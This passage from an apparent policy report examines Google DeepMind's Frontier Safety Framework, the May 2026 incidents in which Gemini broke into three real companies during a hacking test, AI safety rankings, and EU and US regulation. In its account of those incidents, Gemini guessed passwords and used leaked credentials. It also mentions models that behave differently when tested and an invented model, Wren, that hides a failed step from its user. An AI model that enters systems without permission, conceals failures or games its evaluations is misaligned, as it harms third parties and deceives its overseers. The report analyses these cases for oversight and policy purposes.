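In the companies' defence, they have published a good deal that embarrasses them, including break-ins by their own models and signs that oversight is weakening. Outsiders also check some of their work. METR, for example, took no payment for its assessment of Mythos 5.2, but its independence was limited because it relied partly on information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Favourable findings from a company deserve more caution than unfavourable ones, especially when nobody outside could have run the same test.

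Safety research may also speed up the AI development that makes it necessary. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and easier to sell. A company could also use the agents that search for alignment methods to improve capabilities instead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that frontier models already help develop their successors.

This objection applies mainly to alignment training and to automated research. Evaluations and monitoring do little to make a model more capable. The methods that Chen and colleagues found did not obviously make models more capable either, since the models became somewhat worse at following precise instructions. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate capability research, so giving up safety research would probably slow them very little.

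A harder problem is that companies may respond to good safety results by taking more risks. A company that trusts its new monitor may give its agents access to more important systems, which could cancel out the gain in safety.

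## Google DeepMind's own safeguards

Hassabis's request for "robust guardrails" applies to his own company's models too. He told the BBC that Google DeepMind did not always get things right, but "we get it more correct than most". The company publishes rules for its most capable models, along with some of its test results, so outsiders can check at least part of this claim.

### Layers of protection

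AI companies combine several guardrails because each of them sometimes fails.

- Training: the developer teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and to stop when it lacks permission.
- Filters: separate programs check users' requests and the model's answers, and block the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring: staff and software look for longer patterns, such as an account that asks hundreds of innocent-looking questions about one power station.
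- Security of the weights: the company protects the files that hold the model's trained parameters, or weights, against theft and tampering.
- Release decisions: someone decides whether to offer the model at all, to whom and with which features.

Suppose criminals send a model 1,000 dangerous requests. Training makes it refuse 90% of them, a filter blocks 90% of the remaining 100, and monitoring stops half of the last ten, so five get through. This calculation only works if the layers fail independently. If one trick defeats both the training and the filter, all 1,000 requests reach monitoring and 500 get through. If the criminals steal the weights, they can bypass all three layers, as they can with an open-weight model.

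### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out when a model needs stronger protection. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of the framework, the first from May 2024. The latest as of July 2026 was version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Hassabis gave his BBC interview two months before version 3.1 appeared.

The framework centers on critical capability levels, at which a model without extra protection could create a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. For misuse, Google compares the risk with that in a world without generative AI. The definitions in the table are shortened.

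| Area | Critical capability level | Recommended security level for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | 2+ |
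| Acceleration of AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels come from a scale designed by RAND, an American research organisation. Google added "2+", which is level 2 with further measures against dishonest employees and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but it argues that defenders could respond with automated defences and that tighter security would slow innovation. This is a considerable risk, given that a state's hackers carried out the Binance theft.

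Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for "significant" rather than severe harm. They fit the framework's stated aim of addressing risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025). One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and another covers loss of control. A model reaches the loss-of-control level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from use inside the company.

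The framework has no tracked level for cyber. Google also gives no figure for "severe", so it is unclear whether a large number of cheap, moderately damaging attacks like those of autumn 2026 would count.

### An invented model near the cyber threshold

Suppose Google trains a model called Heron and tests it on 20 difficult hacking tasks. The framework calls such a test an early-warning evaluation. Google gives the model tools and extra computing power because people would use these with the finished product. Its experts think a model that solves about 18 of the tasks has probably reached the critical level for cyber. These numbers are invented, and a score alone can't show whether a model has reached that level, because the level depends on how much harm the model would add.

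Google also sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so that it has warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If models improve by two tasks a month and Google assesses them every three months, the threshold can be no higher than 12 tasks, six below the critical level. If progress doubles to four tasks a month, Google has to lower the threshold to six tasks or test more often, both of which the framework allows.

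| Version of Heron | Tasks solved | What happens under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 9 of 20 | Google makes a full assessment before release and treats the cyber risk as acceptable |
| First update | 13 of 20 | Heron crosses the alert threshold, so Google estimates how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan |
| Second update | 18 of 20 | Experts agree that Heron has reached the critical level, so Google must secure the weights and justify any release |

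Google first checks each new version on general benchmarks, and repeats the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine the earlier conclusion about risk.

At the critical level, Google's staff strengthen the guardrails and then try to defeat them. They estimate the remaining risk from the results, the number of people who would have access and the history of similar misuse. They also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk of severe harm is acceptably low, which people outside the project can assess. For Heron, they might propose giving access only to security companies whose identity Google has checked. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, adds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders.

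Two exceptions weaken the procedure. First, Google may raise the alert threshold after Heron crosses it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This makes sense if the test has become too easy, but it also lets the company weaken a safeguard that its model has just triggered. Second, the guardrails against misuse are compulsory only for release outside Google. Staff could keep using and developing Heron without them, provided Google considered the weights secure enough.

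### Who makes the decision

Google can release a model at the critical level only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify this function, and its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but no committee or post. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security, but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

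The people involved have changed since April. Hassabis gave up operational responsibility in August, and Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team could lose independence, access and some of its ability to detect threats. Because the framework doesn't name the decision-makers, outsiders can't tell whether either change affected who approves a release.

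### What Google has published about Gemini

Google reports how its models perform under the framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered the four areas of risk in version 3.0 and included an exploratory approach to misalignment. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model card, a short document describing a model and its risks, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. This real model was therefore in the same position as Heron after its first update.

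The company deserves credit for disclosing this. The disclosure also shows how much depends on the company's judgement, because one level is a warning and the other makes safeguards compulsory.

Google has sometimes published its safety results late. In late March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, about three weeks before it published the model's first safety documentation. Critics found that document thin, and Google published a fuller report at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments that it and other AI companies had made at the Seoul summit, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The company replied that it was honouring those commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

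In the Seoul commitments, companies promised transparency but set no deadline for it, so a formal breach is hard to prove. The complaint was still reasonable because members of the public were using the model, though it was labelled "experimental", before they could read how Google had tested it. Version 3.1 would not prevent a repeat. It requires an assessment before a new model's first release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers, but sets no deadline for publishing the findings.

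### How the company compares with others

The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Seven independent experts graded nine companies, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). They used public data and information from the companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the six subjects they assessed as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

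eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind came third with a score of 2.01 (C), behind Anthropic with 2.66 (C+) and OpenAI with 2.28 (C). Meta was fourth, and the bottom three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. Google DeepMind led none of the six subjects. Anthropic led five and OpenAI led risk assessment, where the reviewers credited its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers.

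Ranking third out of nine companies supports Hassabis's words, but it is much weaker evidence that his company's guardrails are robust. Fortune (2025) reported that in the previous edition, from December 2025, every company received a D or an F for existential safety, the subject closest to his worry about losing control. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that companies were chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. The summer reviewers also found that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

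The index is a limited test of Hassabis's claim. The institute's campaigning probably influenced the choice of subjects, though it doesn't discredit the experts' grades. Much of the score reflects what companies promise and disclose, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. eWeek noted that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

### The Gemini break-ins

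In May 2026 Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills. Irregular, an outside company, ran the test and had also been involved in similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The fictional company's name mistakenly matched a real internet domain, and the test environment had an unintended internet connection, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

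In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it found login details in a public repository and used them. Each time, it stopped once it identified the target as a real company (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal contacted it. Irregular says it informed the AI companies in late July, which would mean Google kept silent for about seven weeks. A Chinese summary of the Journal's report, 凤凰网科技's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), dates the warning to May. Google had not named the three companies or the version of Gemini involved when TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) appeared on 20 September.

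Google said the break-ins caused no damage and were not misalignment, because the model had mistaken its targets for part of the test and stopped when it discovered the error. It compared Gemini to ethical hackers who report security holes through companies' reward programmes. It did not think the incidents required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the company had made sure the three victims knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. She added that the events showed "the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly", according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

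The argument about misalignment is plausible, since the scheme that Google DeepMind's researchers published in 2025 classifies harm that a system causes unknowingly as a mistake. But Anthropic first explained its own incidents similarly, and changed its mind after rerunning them with different evidence. Three cases are also too few to show that Gemini stops reliably, because a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping in all three. Reruns like Anthropic's would be a better test.

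The comparison with ethical hackers is less convincing. A company with a reward programme invites people to look for security flaws and sets rules for them, but nobody had given Gemini permission to enter these systems.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents at all four AI companies were largely one problem at one supplier, and are therefore better evidence of how companies manage suppliers than of what models can do. This explains how Gemini reached the internet but does not clear Google, which chose the supplier. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so both sides seem to have left gaps.

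The framework did little to prevent any of this. It describes how to test a model for dangerous abilities but sets no standard for isolating the test from the internet. It gives a small release to trusted testers as an example of low risk. That may be true of misuse, but it is doubtful when the testers are asking the model to hack. The framework also did not oblige Google to tell anyone. Google aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and three break-ins without damage would hardly qualify. Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, took a broader view when discussing a new system for reporting incidents. He told the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern.

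### What a voluntary framework can guarantee

A published framework makes a company state in advance which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Staff who want to delay a release can point to the text, and critics can show where the company has departed from it. These benefits depend on the company's willingness to accept public embarrassment. Google can also rewrite the framework, and it published four versions in less than two years. Some revisions, such as the tracked levels, made it stricter.

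Google may have chosen the wrong thresholds for the framework, and its tests may not reveal what a model can do. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently, and an assessor inside the company may be under pressure to approve a product. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, which makes it riskier for companies to break their promises, although they still write most of those promises themselves.

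Google may also consider what rival models can already do when it judges whether a release is acceptable. If a competitor has released a model that is as good at hacking as Heron but has weaker safeguards, Google can reason that Heron would add little danger and needs less protection. That can be correct for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

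If Google withheld Heron regardless of what its rivals did, criminals could use a competitor's model instead. Google acknowledges this in the framework, saying its measures would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

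## What "smart regulation" means

Hassabis did not define "smart regulation" in the published BBC interview, but he had made similar remarks before and explained his position more fully later in 2026. Those other remarks make the phrase specific enough to compare with actual laws.

### Hassabis's uses of the phrase

Hassabis said in a podcast that governments, which were then setting up their first AI safety institutes, had to be "very nimble and light-footed with regulation". According to notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he argued that AI rules written five years earlier would have addressed something completely different from today's generative AI.

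At the SXSW festival in London in June 2025, Hassabis advocated "smart, adaptable regulation" that could follow the technology and "what the problems end up being", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025). He also said that countries needed to cooperate more on regulation, but that this was hard in the current geopolitical climate. City AM's *AI regulation needs to be smarter in the UK, urges Deepmind boss* quotes him at the same event asking for AI that is safe, "gets public buy-in" and "unlocks economic value".

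He gave his fullest explanation at Stanford University on 22 May 2026, in a conversation published in June (McDowell, 2026). Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked whether AI laboratories should still regulate themselves or whether the government should step in. Hassabis wanted "some form of government involvement" but said that regulation was usually "too slow". It would have to be "dynamic" and "light, fleet-footed", and to "adapt to where the actual risk is, rather than some kind of perceived risk".

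That answer probably explains what Hassabis meant by "the real risks" in the BBC interview. He seems to have been worried about rules that address dangers people expected years earlier but that never became important. He did not say which dangers he meant.

The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reports that in the talk Hassabis also supported periodic independent evaluations of what models can do and wanted to keep the existing rules for AI in fields such as driving and medicine. In Dublin in October, he said that governments had to strike the right balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times.

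Taken together, his remarks set four conditions for smart regulation:

- It concentrates on the most serious risks.
- Regulators can change it quickly.
- It is reasonably consistent across countries.
- It leaves room for useful innovation.

The condition about consistency comes from his separate remarks on international cooperation, such as his comment in Paris that rules work only if most nations agree to them. He also said at Stanford that the leading laboratories should "probably" inform the rules, because they see the newest developments first. Their input would help regulators but also give the companies influence over their own supervision.

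Some of the conditions conflict. A regulator acting alone can change a rule in weeks, but a hundred governments may need years to agree on the same change. Aiming at the most serious risks is also hard when, as Hassabis conceded at Stanford, the leading scientists "definitely wouldn't agree" on a short list of the checks needed.

### Other ways to regulate AI

Smart regulation, as Hassabis describes it, includes rules specific to AI. Without such rules, ordinary law still applies, so someone who uses a model to defraud people commits fraud, and a victim may be able to sue. But courts mostly act after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

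Under self-regulation, companies set their own limits, as Google does in its Frontier Safety Framework. Hassabis told Levin that the laboratories were in a "prisoners' dilemma", in which each party gains by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. Suppose two companies have similar models ready, and each needs two months to test its model properly. If only one of them tests, the other has the market to itself for two months. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests, whatever its rival does. A law that makes both companies test removes the advantage of skipping.

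Licensing is stricter because a company needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug maker needs approval for a new medicine. The independent evaluations that Hassabis supported at Stanford would amount to licensing only if a bad result could block a release, and he did not say whether it could. He came closer to licensing in July, when he proposed a US watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios.

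Legislators can also pass one broad law for many uses of AI, from hiring software to chatbots. Hassabis's preference for existing rules in driving and medicine suggests he would rather have a narrow law for the most capable models and leave the rest to specialised regulators.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's broad AI Act bans some practices, such as systems that exploit vulnerable people, and sets duties for high-risk uses. Since 2 August 2026 it has also required chatbots to identify themselves as automated, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

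A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models and is much closer to what Hassabis describes. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out two levels of duty, based largely on the computation used in training. The lower level applies to models that can generate language and were trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Their developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

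The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-weight models are not exempt from these extra duties. This is relevant to a concern about misuse that Hassabis raised at Stanford, where he asked how supporters of open-source AI planned to deal with the "bad actor problem".

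These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The European Commission says the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". The law also lets the office appoint independent experts to evaluate models, under procedures set out in an implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex. These evaluations come close to the outside testing Hassabis wants, although the Act does not make them routine.

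The duties for systemic-risk models meet his condition about serious risks fairly well. The copyright policy and the training summary have other purposes. Training computation is also a crude measure of danger, because a small model designed for hacking could fall below the threshold while a larger, harmless one exceeded it. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

The Act is one law for 27 countries, so it does well on consistency within Europe. Its effect on innovation is disputed, and there is little evidence yet because enforcement began only in August 2026.

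### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

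SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI model must contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. These are very close to Hassabis's two main threats.

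The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's law and would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

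| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Close to California's |
| Main safety duty | Assess and reduce risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
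| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The two American laws best match Hassabis's conditions on serious risks and innovation. They leave small companies almost untouched and do not require anyone's permission for a release. But their fines are tiny for the companies they cover. A company with a turnover of €400 billion could face a fine of up to €12 billion in Europe and $1 million for a single violation in California.

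Focusing on catastrophe also leaves gaps. A thousand attacks that each cost their victim $2 million would do $2 billion of damage, but none would meet California's definition. Google would probably not have had to report the Gemini break-ins of May 2026 under SB 53 either, because nobody was hurt and there was no sign that the model had deceived its developer. A regulator who wanted to learn from early warnings would need a lower threshold for reports than for penalties.

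Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework and can revise it at any time, provided it publishes any significant change within 30 days and explains it. The frameworks can therefore adapt quickly, but a company can weaken its promises as fast as it can improve them. Changing the law's definitions still requires the legislature to act, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

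Neither state can make rules consistent across countries, and even their own deadlines for reporting incidents differ. A company can satisfy both deadlines by meeting the stricter one, so the burden of having two such similar laws is modest. It would grow if twenty other states passed laws that differed more.

### Whether "the industry" wants regulation

There is good evidence that some AI companies accept regulation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

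But the industry is divided on regulation. Meta refused to sign the European code, and Elon Musk's X signed only its chapter on safety and security. In Dublin, Brad Smith of Microsoft said some companies have an allergy to regulation and need to get over it, The News International reported.

Signing the European code is also weak evidence that a company wants the law, because the Act applies whether or not it signs, and the code gives it a convenient way to show that it complies. Hassabis would have been more accurate if he had said that several leading companies wanted some regulation of frontier models.

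### Google's record

Google's own positions are mixed. In July 2025 it announced that it would sign the European code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, also warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. A year earlier, Google had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required developers to test their largest models and be able to shut them down. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. TechNet, a trade association that includes Google, opposed SB 53, although members do not always share an association's position.

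Google has been clearer about federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state laws. In comments to the White House in March 2025, it asked the government to support pre-emption of state laws on frontier models. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

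Pre-emption can fit Hassabis's conditions, because one national rule is more consistent than fifty and a company that spends less on lawyers can spend more on safety. The public keeps some protection if Congress passes strong national rules at the same time as it overrides state laws. But if Congress blocks state laws first, as the ten-year ban would have done, and then fails to agree on national rules, frontier models will have no regulation, which Hassabis says he does not want.

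These positions show that Hassabis's employer supported regulation but opposed some of the rules that governments proposed. They do not prove that he was insincere in Delhi, since he ran Google's AI laboratory rather than its lobbying.

### An objection to the phrase

A critic could say that "smart regulation" lets a company support regulation in general while opposing every actual rule, because any real law will fail at least one of Hassabis's four conditions. A company can call a state law inconsistent, a European law slow and a strict law harmful to innovation without saying what it would accept. Smith's request in Dublin for "sensible, balanced" regulation has the same weakness, since no company asks for the opposite.

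The best reply is that badly aimed rules use up engineers' and inspectors' time, delay useful products and give the public a false sense of safety. The history of the AI Act supports Hassabis. The Commission's April 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which are now the main concern of people who worry about catastrophic risk. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, partly in response to ChatGPT. If they had passed the original text quickly, Europe would have had a detailed law that largely failed to cover the systems behind the incidents of 2026.

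That is a reason to write better rules, but not to wait for perfect ones. The legislators did correct the draft, and Europe had some powers over frontier models by August 2026 because they had started early. A company can answer the critic by naming a burdensome rule it would accept. Hassabis did not do this in Delhi, but his July proposal is specific enough for people to judge, so the objection has less force against it than against the phrase he gave the BBC.

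### "The hard thing" for regulators

Hassabis admitted in the BBC interview that keeping up with the pace of AI development was "the hard thing" for regulators. At Stanford he said that there was something new every week and that a rule from two years earlier would be "like ancient history now".

The European timetable supports his point. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years after its proposal, and about three weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Soares, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence.

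Even an urgent amendment to the EU's AI Act took just over eight months. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and the EU fast-tracked them so that they would take effect before the deadlines of August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They entered into force on 27 July. This was the Act's first substantive amendment, and its most significant change was to postpone the duties for many high-risk systems, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The duties for systems used in areas such as employment and education now start in December 2027. This shows that the EU can move a deadline fairly quickly, but writing a good rule for a new danger is harder.

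Legislators can reduce the delay by putting lasting duties in the law, such as assessing severe risks, and leaving the technical details to a regulator or a code of practice. The EU has done this for general-purpose models. The regulator then needs enough experts to keep the details current. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

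Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that pressed the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This would fit Hassabis's idea of targeted rules and is probably the only realistic approach for a team of that size. Touzet also warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. A regulator that reacts only to incidents will adapt quickly to cyberattacks but may respond too late to a pandemic.

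Money and politics also limit enforcement in Europe. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Regulators who expect that response may hesitate to act even when they understand the technology.

The pace is also partly the companies' own choice. Regulators could keep up more easily if developers had to give them access to a new model some weeks before its release, but that would delay the release.

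## The standards body Hassabis proposed in July 2026

Hassabis published his first detailed plan for regulating frontier models on 14 July 2026, five months after he asked for "smart regulation" in Delhi. In the essay, he proposed that the United States set up a Standards Body to test the most capable models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could offer it in the US market.

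Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival laboratories and European officials, according to Axios, and he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. Recent events had made the companies more receptive. In June a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners until it had completed further talks and tests. Claims Journal reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) that both companies considered the government's demands excessive. A company that expects the government to intervene anyway has good reason to prefer a known procedure, so it could support the plan without wanting stricter control.

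### How the tests would work

The Standards Body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing models, and set a threshold on them. A model that reached the threshold would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". Unlike the computation thresholds in European and Californian law, this one would depend on what a model can do.

Frontier Labs would share their models with the body up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a lab that shared its model two days before launch would still follow the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a stricter rule than the essay's.

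The testers would measure what a model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Hassabis suggested testing AI agents for signs of deception and attempts to get around guardrails. He also wanted the body to check for good practice, such as watermarks in AI-generated images and reasoning that people can read.

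The body would update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and drop any that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from another. At first it would write them in consultation with the laboratories, but eventually it should have its own held-out tests, which the laboratories would not see in advance. This matters because a model can do well on a test by training on similar questions. It might score 95% on a public test and 70% on new questions of the same difficulty, and the lower score would be the better guide to its abilities. Held-out tests would not solve the problem of models that behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

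Hassabis wrote that compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the assessment had proved "effective and robust". The requirement would apply to every frontier-class model sold in the United States, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

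Hassabis did not say whether the threshold should depend on how dangerous a model is or on how it compares with the newest models. Suppose a model counts as frontier-class in 2026 because it can help a beginner break into a company's network. If the body raises the threshold in 2027 so that only the newest models meet it, a new open-weight model with the same hacking ability would be exempt, even though it could do as much harm. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities alongside the moving one.

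### An invented release under both stages

Suppose the body uses four benchmarks and treats a model as frontier-class if it scores at least 80% on two of them. A company called Larkfield has a model, Wren, that scores 85%, 82%, 71% and 60%, so it qualifies. A start-up's model that scores 81%, 64%, 58% and 50% is exempt.

Larkfield shares Wren on 30 January and plans to release it on 1 March. By 12 February the testers have found that Wren can carry out most of a network intrusion without help, and that it sometimes hides a failed step from its user. Larkfield's engineers need six weeks to fix both problems.

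| Event | Voluntary stage | Mandatory stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Wren on 30 January | Larkfield can refuse, or share it later | Larkfield must submit Wren if it wants to sell it in the United States |
| The result of 12 February | The testers tell Larkfield, which decides what to do | Wren fails, so Larkfield can't release it in the United States |
| The planned release on 1 March | Larkfield can go ahead without the fix | Larkfield has to wait |
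| The fix on 26 March | Larkfield can add it to a model that people are already using | The body tests Wren again |

In the voluntary stage, Larkfield has two main reasons to wait. It might expect the government to intervene, and it might fear bad publicity, though Hassabis did not say whether the body would publish its results. But if Larkfield waits, a rival could launch on 1 March and take its customers. The mandatory stage removes much of the pressure to launch because the rival has to pass the same tests.

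Even then, Larkfield could release Wren in other countries on 1 March. It could block American users if Wren were a closed model running on its own computers, but if it published the weights on a foreign site, people in the United States could download them. A rule about market access therefore works best against companies with American customers to lose and less well against open-weight models from abroad, although open models were central to the warning Hassabis gave Axios that week.

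### FINRA as a model

Hassabis based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, usually under a government agency's supervision. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Claims Journal says the SEC "essentially farms out oversight" of brokers to FINRA.

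This arrangement lets the regulator hire specialists without depending on a government budget, because the industry pays for its own supervision. FINRA also has power over its members, since firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it and cannot avoid a fine by resigning.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

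Bennett's criticism is especially credible because he ran the department he described. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding badly behaved brokers, but it worked from public records of complaints and regulatory actions. None of these critics shows that the SEC would have done better alone, but their evidence is a good reason to doubt that federal supervision is enough to make an industry-funded regulator strict.

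The comparison also has limits. FINRA can learn from thousands of complaints by cheated investors and punish a broker afterwards. An AI regulator that waited for complaints could be too late to prevent a catastrophe, which is why Hassabis wants tests before release. The AI body would also have far fewer members, so each would have more influence over it than any ordinary brokerage has over FINRA. If five laboratories split a $200 million budget equally, one that left during the voluntary stage would reduce the budget by $40 million.

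### The proposals from Amodei and Altman

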